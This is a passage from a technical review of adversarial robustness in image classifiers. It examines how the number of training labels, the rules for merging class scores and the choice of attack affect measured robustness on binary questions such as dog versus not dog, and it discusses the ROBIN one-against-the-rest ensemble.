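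The accuracies are weaker evidence than the distances because, in Cui and colleagues' separate classification tests, networks were less accurate on hard subsets even without an attack. Giving misclassified pictures a distance of zero, which DeepFool's score doesn't do, would probably widen the gap in distances, because the network is likely to misclassify more pictures in the hard subset.

Li, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, found the same pattern with 11 classes and 1,000 training pictures per class. They trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on each of three datasets. In the first, the classes were photo-editing styles applied to the same image content, so pictures in different classes could be closer together than pictures in the same class. The second had ordinary ImageNet categories, and the third had random pixels in 11 separate brightness bands.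 Under the fast gradient sign method, the network trained on editing styles was the least robust and the one trained on brightness bands was the most robust. Robustness fell when the bands overlapped. The brightness bands are very artificial, but they make it easy to vary the separation between classes without changing the number of classes.

### What a raw gap contains

Li and colleagues also varied the number of classes by training nine networks on handwritten digits, starting with only 0 and 1 and adding one digit at a time up to all ten. Accuracy under the fast gradient sign method fell as digits were added, both when they used all the available training pictures and when they fixed the total at 10,000, so the growing amount of data doesn't explain the fall. Fixing the total reduced the training pictures per digit from 5,000 with two classes to 1,000 with ten, but using all the pictures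 avoids that problem.

*Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) reports a similar decline, with some noise, on handwritten digits, photographed house numbers and CIFAR-10. It also used nested sets of classes and tested several attacks. The paper attributes the decline to more complicated decision boundaries, which would be a learning effect. But the counting effect alone could produce a decline, and neither experiment separates the two effects.

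Adding classes in numerical order also changes how similar the classes are. The digits 0 and 1 are easy to tell apart, but the more similar 4 and 9 appear together only in the full set of ten. In CIFAR-10, cat and dog appear together only when there are at least six classes. The test pictures also change, because Li and colleagues tested each network only on the digit classes it was trained on.

Separating the effects requires the same test pictures throughout and a third measurement, the distance of the ten-label network after merging its answers into two. Let D₂ be the mean distance of the two-label network, D₁₀ that of the ten-label network under the usual untargeted test, and D_m that of the ten-label network after merging. Then

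D₂ − D₁₀ = (D₂ − D_m) + (D_m − D₁₀)

The first bracket is the learning effect. It compares two networks on the same two-answer question, as Qian and colleagues did in their experiment, and can be positive or negative. The second bracket is the counting effect, which can't be negative because of the merging inequality.

Suppose that D₂ is 0.30, D₁₀ is 0.20 and D_m is 0.35. The raw gap of 0.10 is the sum of a counting effect of 0.15 and a learning effect of −0.05. The two-label network is therefore worse at resisting attacks on its recognition of dogs, though someone who compared only 0.30 with 0.20 would conclude that it was better.

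## Scoring a multiclass model on a binary task

A ten-label network and a two-label network can both be tested on classifying pictures as dog or not dog. An attack on either network then succeeds only if it makes this classification wrong. For the ten-label network, the resulting mean distance is D_m, which is used to separate the counting effect from the learning effect.

### The combined criterion

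Qian and colleagues measure this distance by combining two ordinary attacks. On a picture of a dog, they use an untargeted attack, because every other label means "not dog". On any other picture, they use an attack targeted at "dog", because only that label makes the binary answer wrong; changing "cat" to "airplane" still gives "not dog".

Both attacks measure the distance to the same boundary. Let h be dog's lead over the highest other score:

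h(x) = f_dog(x) − max_{j≠dog} f_j(x)

The network labels a picture "dog" when h is positive and something else when h is negative. For a picture of a dog, the untargeted condition is h(x + δ) ≤ 0. For any other picture, the targeted condition is that no class scores higher than dog, which means h(x + δ) ≥ 0. In both cases the perturbation has to bring h to zero, from above for a dog and from below for any other picture. The surface h = 0, where dog ties with the highest-scoring other class, is the only boundary left after merging all the other labels, so the combined criterion gives exactly the merged distance d_m.

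The full procedure is as follows.

```
h(x) = f_dog(x) − max over j ≠ dog of f_j(x)

for each test picture x:
    if x shows a dog:
        if h(x) ≤ 0:  d = 0
        else:         d = size of the smallest δ found with h(x + δ) ≤ 0
        add d to the list DOG
    else:
        if h(x) ≥ 0:  d = 0
        else:         d = size of the smallest δ found with h(x + δ) ≥ 0
        add d to the list NOT_DOG

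report mean(DOG), mean(NOT_DOG) and the average of these two means
```

The same code works for the two-label network, where "not dog" is the only other class.

The code sets d to zero when the binary answer is wrong, not when only the fine label is wrong, so a cat that the network labels "airplane" keeps a positive distance. In the two-dimensional example with three class centres, the classifier labels a cat at (3, 4) "airplane". Its ordinary untargeted distance is therefore zero, but its distance to the dog region is 1.41. An evaluator who reuses code from an ordinary robustness test may count this picture as zero or drop it, which would distort only the multiclass network's score.

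One can wrap the network so that it returns only f_dog and the highest other score, then run an untargeted attack on every picture instead of switching between two attacks. This works even with DeepFool, which cannot target a class. But DeepFool then cannot use the separate scores of the other classes. On the three-pixel dog, it would compare dog only with cat, the runner-up, and return 0.3 instead of 0.2. For pictures of dogs, it is therefore safer to attack the original network.

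### The averages in the plane

Suppose a two-class classifier labels an input (u, v) in the plane example "dog" when u + v is below 2.5 and "not dog" otherwise. Its boundary is the line u + v = 2.5, and the distance from (u, v) to that line is |u + v − 2.5| / √2.

| Input | Three classes, untargeted | Three classes, combined criterion | Two classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog (0.5, 0) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.414 |
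| Cat (3.5, 3.5) | 0.416 | 1.581 | 3.182 |
| Airplane (0, 5) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.768 |
| Mean | 1.305 | 1.694 | 2.121 |

The two-class classifier leads by 0.816 under the usual untargeted test and by 0.428 under the combined criterion. About 48% of the original gap therefore came from counting cat–airplane errors, and the rest comes from differences between the two classifiers' boundaries around dogs.

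The two-class classifier still leads only because of the cat, where its distance is larger by 1.6. The three-class classifier has the larger distance on both the dog and the airplane, but its combined advantage on those two is smaller.

### Class weights and constant answers

A plain mean over the test set gives most of the weight to pictures that don't show a dog. These make up two out of three inputs in the plane, and 90% of a test set with ten equally common classes. On that test set, a network that returns "not dog" for every picture has a robust accuracy of 90% at every budget. A useful network with a robust accuracy of 80% on dogs and 85% on everything else would get only 84.5%.

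The mean distance has the same problem, but worse. No perturbation changes the constant network's answer, so the distance is infinite for pictures without dogs, which makes the mean and median infinite too. If the evaluator caps each distance at M, the constant network's mean distance is 0.9M, which few real networks could match.

A class-balanced average gives the two halves equal weight:

balanced score = ½ · (mean over dogs) + ½ · (mean over all other pictures)

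This lowers the constant network's robust accuracy to 50% and leaves the useful network at 82.5%. But the constant network's capped distance is 0.5M, which could exceed a useful network's if M is large. Reporting each half separately shows the problem, since the constant network scores zero on dogs.

In the plane, the balanced averages are 1.645 for the three-class classifier and 1.945 for the two-class one, so the gap shrinks again, to 0.30. The three-class classifier is slightly more robust on the dog (1.5 against 1.414), but the two-class classifier is clearly more robust on the other inputs (2.475 against 1.791).

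Real classes also differ in how easily attacks move pictures out of and into them. *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (2022) calls these differences source-class and target-class fairness. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, it measures the first by the average number of attack steps needed for pictures of each class, and the second by how often attacks end in each class. The dog half of the combined criterion depends on how easily pictures leave the dog class and the other half on how easily they enter it, so a network could do well on one half and badly on the other.

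The average distance for "not dog" images can hide large differences between the original classes. *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes groups of related classes in CIFAR-10, such as automobile and truck, or airplane and ship. It uses such a relation to adjust the robustness of cats by changing only how training treats dogs. If cats lie close to the dog boundary and trucks lie far from it, their average distance represents neither class well, so the distances for each original class are worth reporting too.

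Imbalance affects training as well as scoring. The two-label network trains on nine pictures without a dog for every picture with one, whereas no class dominates the ten-label network's training set. Qian and colleagues had this problem with ROBIN, a classifier that combines ten binary networks, one for each class, and returns the class whose network gives the highest score. They sampled the training pictures so that each batch had as many from the network's own class as from the other nine combined.

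The sampling had mixed effects. When ROBIN was trained and tested at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the sampling raised its accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images from 76.0% to 80.5% but lowered its robust accuracy from 46.5% to 44.8%. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, both accuracies rose by about one percentage point. These results are for the ten-class task, so they don't show how the sampling affects accuracy on the dog question alone. But they suggest that a binary network's robustness depends partly on how its developers balanced the training data, so a comparison should state how they did it.

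### Rules for merging the scores

The combined criterion uses the highest-score rule, which checks whether the class with the highest score is "dog". Other merging rules add up the probabilities or the logits of all the non-dog classes and compare the total with dog's. If a network gives probabilities of 0.40 for dog, 0.35 for cat and 0.25 for airplane, the highest-score rule classifies the image as dog, but summing the probabilities classifies it as not dog, because cat and airplane total 0.60.

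| Merging rule | Dog | Not dog | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 0.40 | 0.35 | Dog |
| Summed probabilities | 0.40 | 0.60 | Not dog |
| Summed logits, if the logits are 2.08, 1.95 and 1.61 | 2.08 | 3.56 | Not dog |
| Summed logits, if the logits are −0.92, −1.05 and −1.39 | −0.92 | −2.44 | Dog |

Both sets of logits in the table give the same probabilities, because adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax output. It does change a sum over nine classes by nine times that constant, while the dog logit changes by the constant only once. The answer can therefore change when the network's probabilities don't, so summed logits are a poor way to score a network.

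The other two rules are both reasonable. The highest-score rule keeps the label that the network would actually return, and summed probabilities use everything the network computes about the chance of a dog. With summed probabilities, the boundary is where

f_dog(x) = log Σ_{j≠dog} exp f_j(x)

The right-hand side, known as LogSumExp, is at least as large as the highest other score, and with ten classes it can exceed that score by up to log 9, about 2.2. The region labelled "dog" is therefore smaller than under the highest-score rule. Switching to summed probabilities can only reduce the distance for a correctly classified dog and only increase it for a correctly classified picture of something else. In the plane, the cat's distance rises from 1.581 to about 1.65, and the other two hardly change. Someone who chose the rule after seeing the results could favour one half of the test over the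 other.

The attack has to use the same scoring rule as the evaluator. Suppose the evaluator uses the highest-score rule, but the attack stops when the summed probabilities favour the wrong answer. On a picture of a dog, the attack may stop when dog has probability 0.40 and the other two classes have 0.35 and 0.25. The network's label is still "dog", so the reported distance is too small. On a picture of a cat, the attack continues past the highest-score boundary until dog's probability exceeds 0.5, so the reported distance is too large.

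The loss that guides the search can differ from the test for success, as long as that test uses the right rule. *Superclass Adversarial Attack* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2022) compared 15 loss functions for moving a picture out of its group of similar classes, always judging success by the highest-scoring class. The table gives some of the results for adversarially trained networks after 100 steps of projected gradient descent at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Each figure is the share of pictures whose predicted label stayed in the right group, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

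| What the loss reduces | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| (No attack) | 76.5% | 64.2% |
| Highest logit in the group | 28.2% | 24.5% |
| Sum of the group's logits | 35.4% | 29.0% |
| LogSumExp of the group's logits | 27.8% | 24.6% |
| Sum of the group's probabilities | 27.1% | 21.8% |
| Sum of probability times logit | 26.3% | 21.7% |
| Each class's probability, through separate cross-entropy terms | 72.1% | 37.2% |

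All of these losses except the last also increase the value of the strongest class outside the group. The separate cross-entropy terms do badly because lowering the probability of one class raises the others, including those in the same group. Summed logits also do worse than most, probably because they give equal weight to classes that are already far behind. On CIFAR-100, using summed logits would overstate the network's robust accuracy by about nine percentage points compared with the best loss in the table.

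When the question is whether a picture shows a dog, these differences matter mainly if more than one class counts as correct, which is not the case for a picture of a dog. If the picture shows a cat, all nine classes other than "dog" in a ten-label network count as correct, but the attack can simply target "dog".

### Attacks on groups of classes

Some binary tasks have several classes on each side, such as telling animals from vehicles. For these, an attack on a picture of a cat has to reach any of the vehicle classes, and an attack on a truck any of the animal classes. If G is the group that contains the correct label, the distance is

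d_m(x, y) = min over t ∉ G of d_t(x)

This is the earlier identity for untargeted distances, restricted to classes outside the group. When one group is "dog" and the other contains all the remaining classes, the identity reduces to the combined criterion.

*Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* (2020) grouped labels in this way and ruled out errors within a group. *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Virmaux and colleagues, 2021) turned projected gradient descent into a general test. Its hierarchical attack runs a targeted attack toward each class outside the correct group, starting each time from a random point within the budget, and stops as soon as one succeeds. The picture counts as robust if every run fails. Measuring a distance instead would require running a minimum-norm attack toward each of these classes and keeping the smallest result.

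The algorithm has a small gap because it counts a run as successful only if the final label is the exact target class. If a run on a cat targets "truck" and ends at "ship", it has turned an animal into a vehicle, but the algorithm counts it as a failure. Checking the label's group after every step would catch these cases.

### How often untargeted errors stay in the group

Ma and colleagues developed the attack because untargeted attacks often cause harmless errors. When an untargeted attack made adversarially trained networks mislabel CIFAR-10 pictures, 75.56% of the wrong labels were still in the right group, animals or vehicles. On CIFAR-100, which has 20 groups of five classes, the share was 39.06%. They compare these figures with chance rates of 50% and 5%. A wrong label picked at random would be in the right group slightly less often, about 47% and 4% of the time, because the correct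 class is not among the options.

The CIFAR-100 figure is uncertain, because the accuracies that Ma and colleagues report for an adversarially trained network under the same kind of attack (21.36% for the exact class and 37.80% for the group) imply that only about 21% of errors stayed in the group. That is still five times the chance rate. Their CIFAR-10 figures are much more consistent with each other.

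Errors on ImageNet follow the same pattern. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021) examined 115,695 adversarial examples and found that 90.6% of those made from pictures of organisms were classified as another organism. Organisms make up 410 of the 1,000 classes, so random wrong labels would often be organisms too. The result for domesticated animals is stronger evidence because 83.5% of errors stayed within their 123 classes, compared with about 12% if the wrong labels were random.

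When the binary task is to detect dogs, most random errors on pictures of other things would leave the binary answer correct. For a cat in CIFAR-10, eight of the nine wrong labels still mean "not dog". Running an untargeted attack and then checking its result against the binary answer would therefore make a ten-label network look far more robust than it is, because the attack stops once it finds a mistake that is easier to cause than "dog".

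### Untargeted and all-target results

The table compares the two attacks on networks that Ma and colleagues trained in several ways. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between a network's outputs on the original and the perturbed picture. Each figure is the share of pictures to which the network gives a label in the right group. Both attacks use 20 steps and limit the perturbation to an ℓ∞ norm of 8/255.

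| Dataset and training | No attack | Untargeted | All-target |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 98.9% | 79.7% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 97.5% | 87.4% | 72.0% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 95.7% | 88.2% | 79.8% |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 82.6% | 24.9% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial | 69.8% | 37.8% | 24.6% |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial with targets outside the group | 75.0% | 41.3% | 22.1% |
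| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 67.7% | 41.5% | 30.0% |

The problem is clearest with the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, which still distinguishes animals from vehicles on 79.7% of pictures under the untargeted attack but on none under the all-target attack.

The choice of attack can also reverse the ranking of two training methods. On CIFAR-100, training against attacks aimed at random classes outside the group scores 3.5 points better than standard adversarial training when both are evaluated with the untargeted attack, but 2.5 points worse when both are evaluated with the all-target attack. The reversal is small, and the all-target figures for CIFAR-100 come from only 1,000 pictures.

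Another experiment, with two smaller networks on CIFAR-10, showed a much larger reversal. Ma and colleagues trained one network with standard adversarial training. For the other, they added a second loss term, based on the summed probabilities of each group, to discourage errors between groups. Under an untargeted attack, the network with the extra term classified 87.4% of pictures into the right group, against 84.1% for the standard one. Under the all-target attack, its group accuracy was only 22.3%, against 77.4% for the standard one. Adding the group term to the untargeted attack's loss didn't reveal this weakness, since the group accuracy of the network trained with that term was still 81.1%.

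Besides its goal, the all-target attack has the advantage of running up to 95 times per picture on CIFAR-100, while the untargeted attack runs once. Kumano and colleagues provide a fairer comparison by also testing a single run with a group loss. On their adversarially trained CIFAR-100 network, a standard untargeted attack left 43.1% of pictures in the right group, even though it continued until the group changed or the steps ran out. A single run with the best group loss left 26.3%, and trying every target left 25.4%. So most of the difference comes from the goal, not the extra runs.

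Trying every target is also slow, taking Kumano and colleagues 170 minutes when they went through the classes in a fixed order and 138 minutes when they started with the highest-scoring ones. Trying only the five highest-scoring classes outside the group took 7 minutes and left 25.7% robust accuracy, almost the same as trying them all. On 5,000 ImageNet images, the five-target version took 9 minutes and left 21.9%, while trying every target took about 25 hours and left 20.6%. The five-target version is a good compromise for measuring robust accuracy at one budget, but it is less safe for measuring distances.

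### Other goals and two-stage classifiers

Some tasks don't divide the classes into fixed groups. *Group-based Robustness* (Lin, Lucas and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker who wants to make self-driving cars brake suddenly. The attacker gains from turning a 120 km/h sign into a 60 km/h sign or a stop sign, but not from turning a 20 km/h sign into a 60 km/h one. The paper therefore defines the attacker's goal as a list of permitted pairs of source and target classes. An untargeted attack permits every pair of different classes. The combined criterion permits every pair in which exactly one class is "dog".

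Their MDMAX loss searches for all the permitted targets of a picture at once. If T is the set of target classes, the loss is (apart from a tiny constant)

Σ_{i∉T} max( f_i(x) − max_{t∈T} f_t(x), 0 )

The loss reaches zero when some target class scores at least as high as every class outside T. For a picture of a dog, T contains all the other classes, and the loss is h(x) as long as h is positive. For any other picture, T contains only "dog", and the loss is the sum of the amounts by which other classes still outscore dog. Lin and colleagues report that attacks with their new losses succeed about as often as trying every target separately, and reduce computation by a factor of up to the number of targets.

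They also checked whether the usual measures could replace the group measure. For each of several architectures and two norms, they trained 100 traffic-sign networks that differed only in their random initial weights. The correlation of group-based robustness with accuracy, untargeted robustness and targeted robustness was always between −0.4 and 0.4. Among such networks, the untargeted score is therefore a weak predictor of which one better resists a particular set of errors. The measures might agree better across networks trained by different methods, which vary much more.

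Some classifiers choose the group before the class, so they need no merging rule. *Explainable Adversarial Attacks on Coarse-to-Fine Classifiers* (Heidarizadeh, Hatfield and colleagues, 2025) attacks an ImageNet system in which one network picks one of eight groups, such as dog, bird or vehicle, and a separate network for each group picks the exact class. The coarse attack has to change the group, and the fine attack has to change the class within the same group.

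With DeepFool, the coarse attack needed an average relative ℓ2 perturbation of 0.0045 and the fine attack 0.0020, and both succeeded on every picture. On average, changing the group therefore took a perturbation 2.25 times as large as changing the class within it. The paper's own attack shifts the network's attention, as estimated by a method that traces each answer back to the pixels. It wasn't designed to measure distance and is unsuitable for doing so, because its coarse version needed perturbations at least six times as large as DeepFool's. The factor of 2.25 doesn't isolate the counting effect, because the coarse and fine answers come from separate networks trained on different labels.

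## The 2020 experiment on CIFAR-10

Earlier experiments on the number of classes changed the test along with the labels. In their 2020 preprint, Qian and colleagues kept the pictures and the question fixed and varied only the training labels. They also scored every network by the combined criterion, which removes the counting effect, so any remaining gap is a learning effect.

### From two labels to ten

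For each run, they put the ten CIFAR-10 classes in a random order and made the first one the class to detect. The network MODEL[j] has a separate label for each of classes 1 to j − 1 and one shared label, OTHER[j], for classes j to 10. If the order starts with dog, cat and airplane, the labels are as follows.

| Network | Labels | Training pictures labelled OTHER |
|---|---|---|
| MODEL[2] | dog, OTHER | 90% |
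| MODEL[3] | dog, cat, OTHER | 80% |
| MODEL[4] | dog, cat, airplane, OTHER | 70% |
| MODEL[10] | all ten classes separately | 10% |

Each run has nine such networks. Cats are harder to classify and easier to attack than airplanes, so Qian and colleagues averaged the results over 20 random orders of the classes. The order matters most in the middle of the range, where it determines which classes get their own labels. MODEL[10] has the same ten labels in every order, and only the question it is tested on changes.

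All the networks were ResNet-18s, a common image network with 18 layers. They trained for 80 epochs (passes through the training set). Ten steps of projected gradient descent with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 generated the adversarial examples, whose share of each batch rose gradually from 0% to 50% at epoch 40 and 100% at the end.

Robust accuracy on the binary question fell as the number of labels rose. Reducing the labels from ten to six improved it little, but reducing them to four or two improved it much more. The two-label networks also had larger distances to the decision boundary than the ten-label ones. According to Qian and colleagues, the advantage of fewer labels grew at perturbation budgets above the one used in training. Networks with fewer labels were sometimes slightly less accurate on unaltered pictures, but their higher accuracy under attack offset this loss.

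The preprint shows these results only in graphs, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The test budget in one graph is also unclear. The graph plots robust accuracy at ε = 1, but the appendix gives the test budget as 0.5, the same as the training budget. Elsewhere the preprint gives identical results once under a budget of 0.5 and once under 1.0, so the budget in this graph could be either.

### Ordinary and adversarial training

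Qian and colleagues then repeated the experiment with ordinary training, now measuring accuracy on the binary question with unaltered pictures. This time, accuracy rose slightly with the number of labels.

Either result is plausible. A two-label network has an easier task and is trained directly on the question used in the test. A ten-label network gets more information from its labels, which also distinguish cats from airplanes. Qian and colleagues conclude that the easier task matters more in adversarial training and the extra information matters more in ordinary training. They find this surprising because adversarial training differs from ordinary training only in its loss function.

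However, this comparison changes the test as well as the training, because the ordinary networks were tested on unaltered pictures and the adversarially trained ones on perturbed pictures. Adversarially trained networks with few labels could also be slightly less accurate on unaltered pictures, so finer labels may improve accuracy on those pictures under both kinds of training. The difference would then come from the perturbations in the test.

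Measuring the minimal perturbation distance of the ordinary networks would help settle this. Their robust accuracy at a budget of 0.5 would probably be close to zero whatever their labels, but their distances could still differ. It would also show how labels affect the boundary when training involves no attack.

### The training attack as an explanation

The ten-label network may do worse because of the attacks used to train it, rather than because of its labels. Some of those attacks aim for errors that aren't counted in the test, such as labelling a cat "airplane", so the network gets less training against errors that are counted, such as labelling a cat "dog". The attacks used to train the two-label network all aim for errors that are counted.

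A simple count shows how quickly the irrelevant errors build up. For a picture of a dog, every wrong label changes the binary answer. For any other picture, only one of the j − 1 wrong labels does. Since dogs make up a tenth of the pictures, the average share of wrong labels that matter is

0.1 + 0.9 / (j − 1)

This share is 100% for two labels, 40% for four, 28% for six and 20% for ten. It barely changes between ten labels and six and then rises steeply, much like the robust accuracy in the experiment. The match is only suggestive, because an attack doesn't produce all wrong labels equally often. For example, it will push a cat towards "dog" more often than towards "airplane".

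A third network would distinguish between the two explanations. It would have all ten labels, but its training attack would use the combined criterion, seeking only errors that change the binary answer. The network would then train on the perturbed picture with its usual label, such as "cat".

Suppose the two-label network has a robust accuracy of 80% on the binary question and the standard ten-label network has 74%. If the third network also reached 80%, the training attack would explain the whole six-point gap, and if it stayed at 74%, the labels would explain it. At 78%, four of the six points would come from the attack and two from the labels.

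Nobody seems to have run exactly this control, but *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (Zhang and Evans, 2018) comes close. It uses a cost matrix, a table that marks which changes of class matter. For the dog question, the matrix would mark the nine changes from dog to another class and the nine from another class to dog, out of 90 possible changes. Zhang and Evans trained ten-class CIFAR-10 networks with only one of these sets of nine marked, and compared them with a network trained to resist all 90 changes.

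Their measure was certified robust error, the share of pictures for which a verification method could not rule out an error that matters. At an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, training for the relevant errors had these effects:

| Errors that count | Trained against all errors | Trained against these errors |
|---|---|---|
| From dog to any other class | 57.2% | 28.9% |
| From truck to any other class | 35.6% | 15.4% |
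| From any other class to deer | 17.0% | 3.8% |
| From any other class to ship | 9.4% | 3.1% |

The labels were the same in both columns, so the choice of which errors to train against can by itself make a large difference. Zhang and Evans argue that training against all errors uses much of a network's capacity on unimportant ones. Ordinary accuracy did not drop, and in the ship task classification error fell from 31.8% to 24.8%.

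These figures probably overstate what the control would find. A network can reduce errors from dog to other classes partly by predicting "dog" more readily, which would make the opposite errors easier to cause. Marking both halves of the matrix would prevent this. Zhang and Evans also tuned the weight of the robustness term separately for each task. The certified error is an upper bound, so part of its fall may come from tighter bounds.

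Their method works only for small networks. *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (2023) has the same goal but uses a certification method that scales better, so a certified version of the control may be feasible for a ResNet-18.

By contrast, leaving out the irrelevant errors didn't help the CIFAR-100 network that Ma and colleagues trained only against attacks aimed outside the correct group. Under the all-target attack at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, it kept 39.2% of pictures in the right group, compared with 43.6% for standard adversarial training. But each training attack aimed at a random one of 95 outside classes, most of which were probably far away, so the network was rarely trained against the attacks that were hardest to resist. This problem would not arise in the dog question, where the only target for a picture of a cat is "dog".

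Qian and colleagues suggest that an airport scanner could be more robust if it only classified items as dangerous or not. But if the training attack causes the gap, developers could keep the scanner's detailed labels and train it against different attacks.

### Class balance and the strength of the attacks

Class imbalance could also favour the two-label network. The appendix on the MODEL[j] experiment doesn't mention balancing the training pictures, so the network can reduce its training loss by leaning towards OTHER on ambiguous pictures. If the reported accuracy is a plain average over the test set, this tendency also raises the network's score, as it would for a network that always outputs "not dog".

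The appendix also doesn't explain how Qian and colleagues computed the distances or how they counted misclassified pictures. Both could affect the comparison.

The preprint describes only projected gradient descent and Carlini and Wagner's attack, which are weaker than current ensembles. AutoAttack, one such ensemble, appeared a month later in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). On one randomized CIFAR-10 defence, at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, robust accuracy was 49.1% under AutoAttack's best single attack and 48.0% under the full ensemble. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) also describes ensembles as generally better than single attacks for evaluating robustness.

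Stronger attacks could widen or narrow the gap between the distances for two labels and for ten, so it would be safer to compare these distances at the attack frontier.

### ROBIN

Qian and colleagues also built ROBIN, their ten-class classifier, from ten two-label networks, each separating one class from the rest. They trained each network adversarially and independently.

This is a separate comparison because any wrong class counts as a failure for both ROBIN and the single ten-label network. ROBIN's result doesn't show how robust any one of its networks is at its own task. On a picture of a dog, the dog network might give a score of 0.7 and the cat network 0.8. ROBIN would then return "cat" even though the dog network's answer is still correct.

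Standard attacks expect a single network, so Qian and colleagues adapted them in three ways:

- Best Arm attacks each of the ten networks separately and succeeds if any of the resulting pictures makes ROBIN return a wrong class.
- Top 2 attacks the two networks with the highest scores at the same time, trying to lower the highest score and raise the second-highest.
- Softmax treats the ten scores as the logits of one large network and attacks that.

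ROBIN's apparent lead over a single network depends on the attack. For a ResNet-18 at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, with ten steps of projected gradient descent, ROBIN had a robust accuracy of 69.4% under Top 2, 67.4% under Best Arm and 63.6% under Softmax. The single network had 61.7%. If Best Arm had been the only attack used on ROBIN, its lead would have appeared to be almost six points instead of about two.

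The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for the strongest of the three attacks, run for 20 steps. Training and testing used the same budgets, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 8/255 for ℓ∞. "CNN" is a smaller convolutional network.

| Network and norm | Unaltered, single | Unaltered, ROBIN | Attacked, single | Attacked, ROBIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, ℓ2 | 74.3% | 75.8% | 47.4% | 55.4% |
| CNN, ℓ∞ | 63.3% | 58.5% | 30.3% | 33.6% |
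| ResNet-18, ℓ2 | 89.0% | 86.9% | 61.5% | 63.5% |
| ResNet-18, ℓ∞ | 76.6% | 80.5% | 43.2% | 44.4% |
| ResNet-50, ℓ2 | 90.6% | 88.3% | 61.2% | 63.4% |
| ResNet-50, ℓ∞ | 80.7% | 84.7% | 43.9% | 44.7% |

ROBIN is more robust in every row, but only by 0.8 to 2.2 points for the ResNets. Its accuracy on unaltered pictures is about two points lower than the single network's for the ResNets under ℓ2 and about four points higher under ℓ∞.

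The two-point lead for ResNet-18 under ℓ2 may be partly chance. Without class-balanced sampling, ROBIN led by only 0.3 points at the same budget with ten steps, 63.2% to 62.9%. With balanced sampling it led by 1.9 points, 63.6% to 61.7%. Most of this increase came from the single network, which scored 1.2 points lower in the second comparison even though the sampling applied only to ROBIN. The difference presumably comes from separate training runs. (The appendix labels this budget 1.0 instead of 0.5. The effect of balanced sampling given earlier for an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 follows the appendix's labels.)

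Which classifier is more robust also depends on the perturbation budget. In the comparison with balanced sampling, the single network led by 77.9% to 76.5% at half the training budget, but ROBIN led by 34.0% to 28.1% at twice the training budget, so their robustness–perturbation curves cross. If the five measured points are joined with straight lines, the area under ROBIN's curve up to three times the training budget is about 7% larger than the area under the single network's.

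ROBIN's lead could shrink under a better attack. On the small CNN with ℓ2 perturbations, the single network's accuracy was 47.9% under Carlini and Wagner's attack and 47.4% under projected gradient descent, but ROBIN's was 65.6% and 55.4%. Carlini and Wagner's attack therefore missed successful perturbations for ROBIN on at least a tenth of the pictures, which suggests that they can be unusually hard to find.

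Qian and colleagues attribute ROBIN's robustness to differences in direction between its networks' gradients. For each picture, they compared the gradient of the correct class's network with those of the other nine and took the highest cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. This highest similarity averaged about 0.2 for ResNet-18, so a small step that lowers the correct score does little to raise any other score. The gradients had more similar directions in an ensemble of five ordinary ten-class networks.

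They also point out that Best Arm and Softmax mostly fool ROBIN on the same pictures. Best Arm succeeded on 3,263, Softmax on 3,641, and both on 3,259. But these totals match the error rates on all 10,000 test pictures, so they should include about 1,300 that ROBIN mislabels without an attack. Without those, Softmax succeeded on about 19% more pictures than Best Arm, so attacking several networks at once does seem to help.

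ROBIN is also ten times as large as the single network. Qian and colleagues argue that size alone usually isn't enough to improve robustness, since ResNet-50 is about as robust as ResNet-18 in their results. Comparing ROBIN with an ensemble of ten ordinary ten-class networks would be fairer, but the researchers used their ensemble of five only to compare gradients.

Other ways of splitting the task worked less well. Deciding between every pair of classes greatly reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures. A two-stage classifier, which first separated animals from objects and then picked the exact class, was less robust than a single network, so splitting a task into simpler ones does not by itself make a classifier more robust.

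### Later work

There seems to be no published replication of the MODEL[j] experiment or of ROBIN, and no published test of ROBIN with stronger attacks, though a short search could miss one. Abernethy, Awasthi and Kale (2021), in *A Multiclass Boosting Framework for Achieving Fast and Provable Adversarial Robustness*, use the term "one-vs-all" for a loss function that counts any wrong label. Their method combines multiclass networks, so it doesn't test ROBIN's design.

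One-against-the-rest classifiers can sometimes be evaluated without attacks. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) had already used the one-against-the-rest approach to extend robust tree models to many classes. Its simplest models add up many rules that each look at a single pixel. Under ℓ∞ every pixel can change independently, so one can find the worst change for each pixel separately and compute the robust error exactly. For full decision trees, the paper gives an upper bound on the robust error, which was 74.7% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. These results don't depend on the strength of an attack, but the method doesn't carry over to deep networks like ROBIN's.

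Ma and colleagues made the closest later comparison of coarse and fine training labels. They built a two-stage CIFAR-10 classifier in which one network learns only to separate animals from vehicles and two others pick the exact class. Under the all-target attack with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255, the two-stage classifier put 79.5% of pictures in the right group, compared with 72.0% for their single ten-label network.

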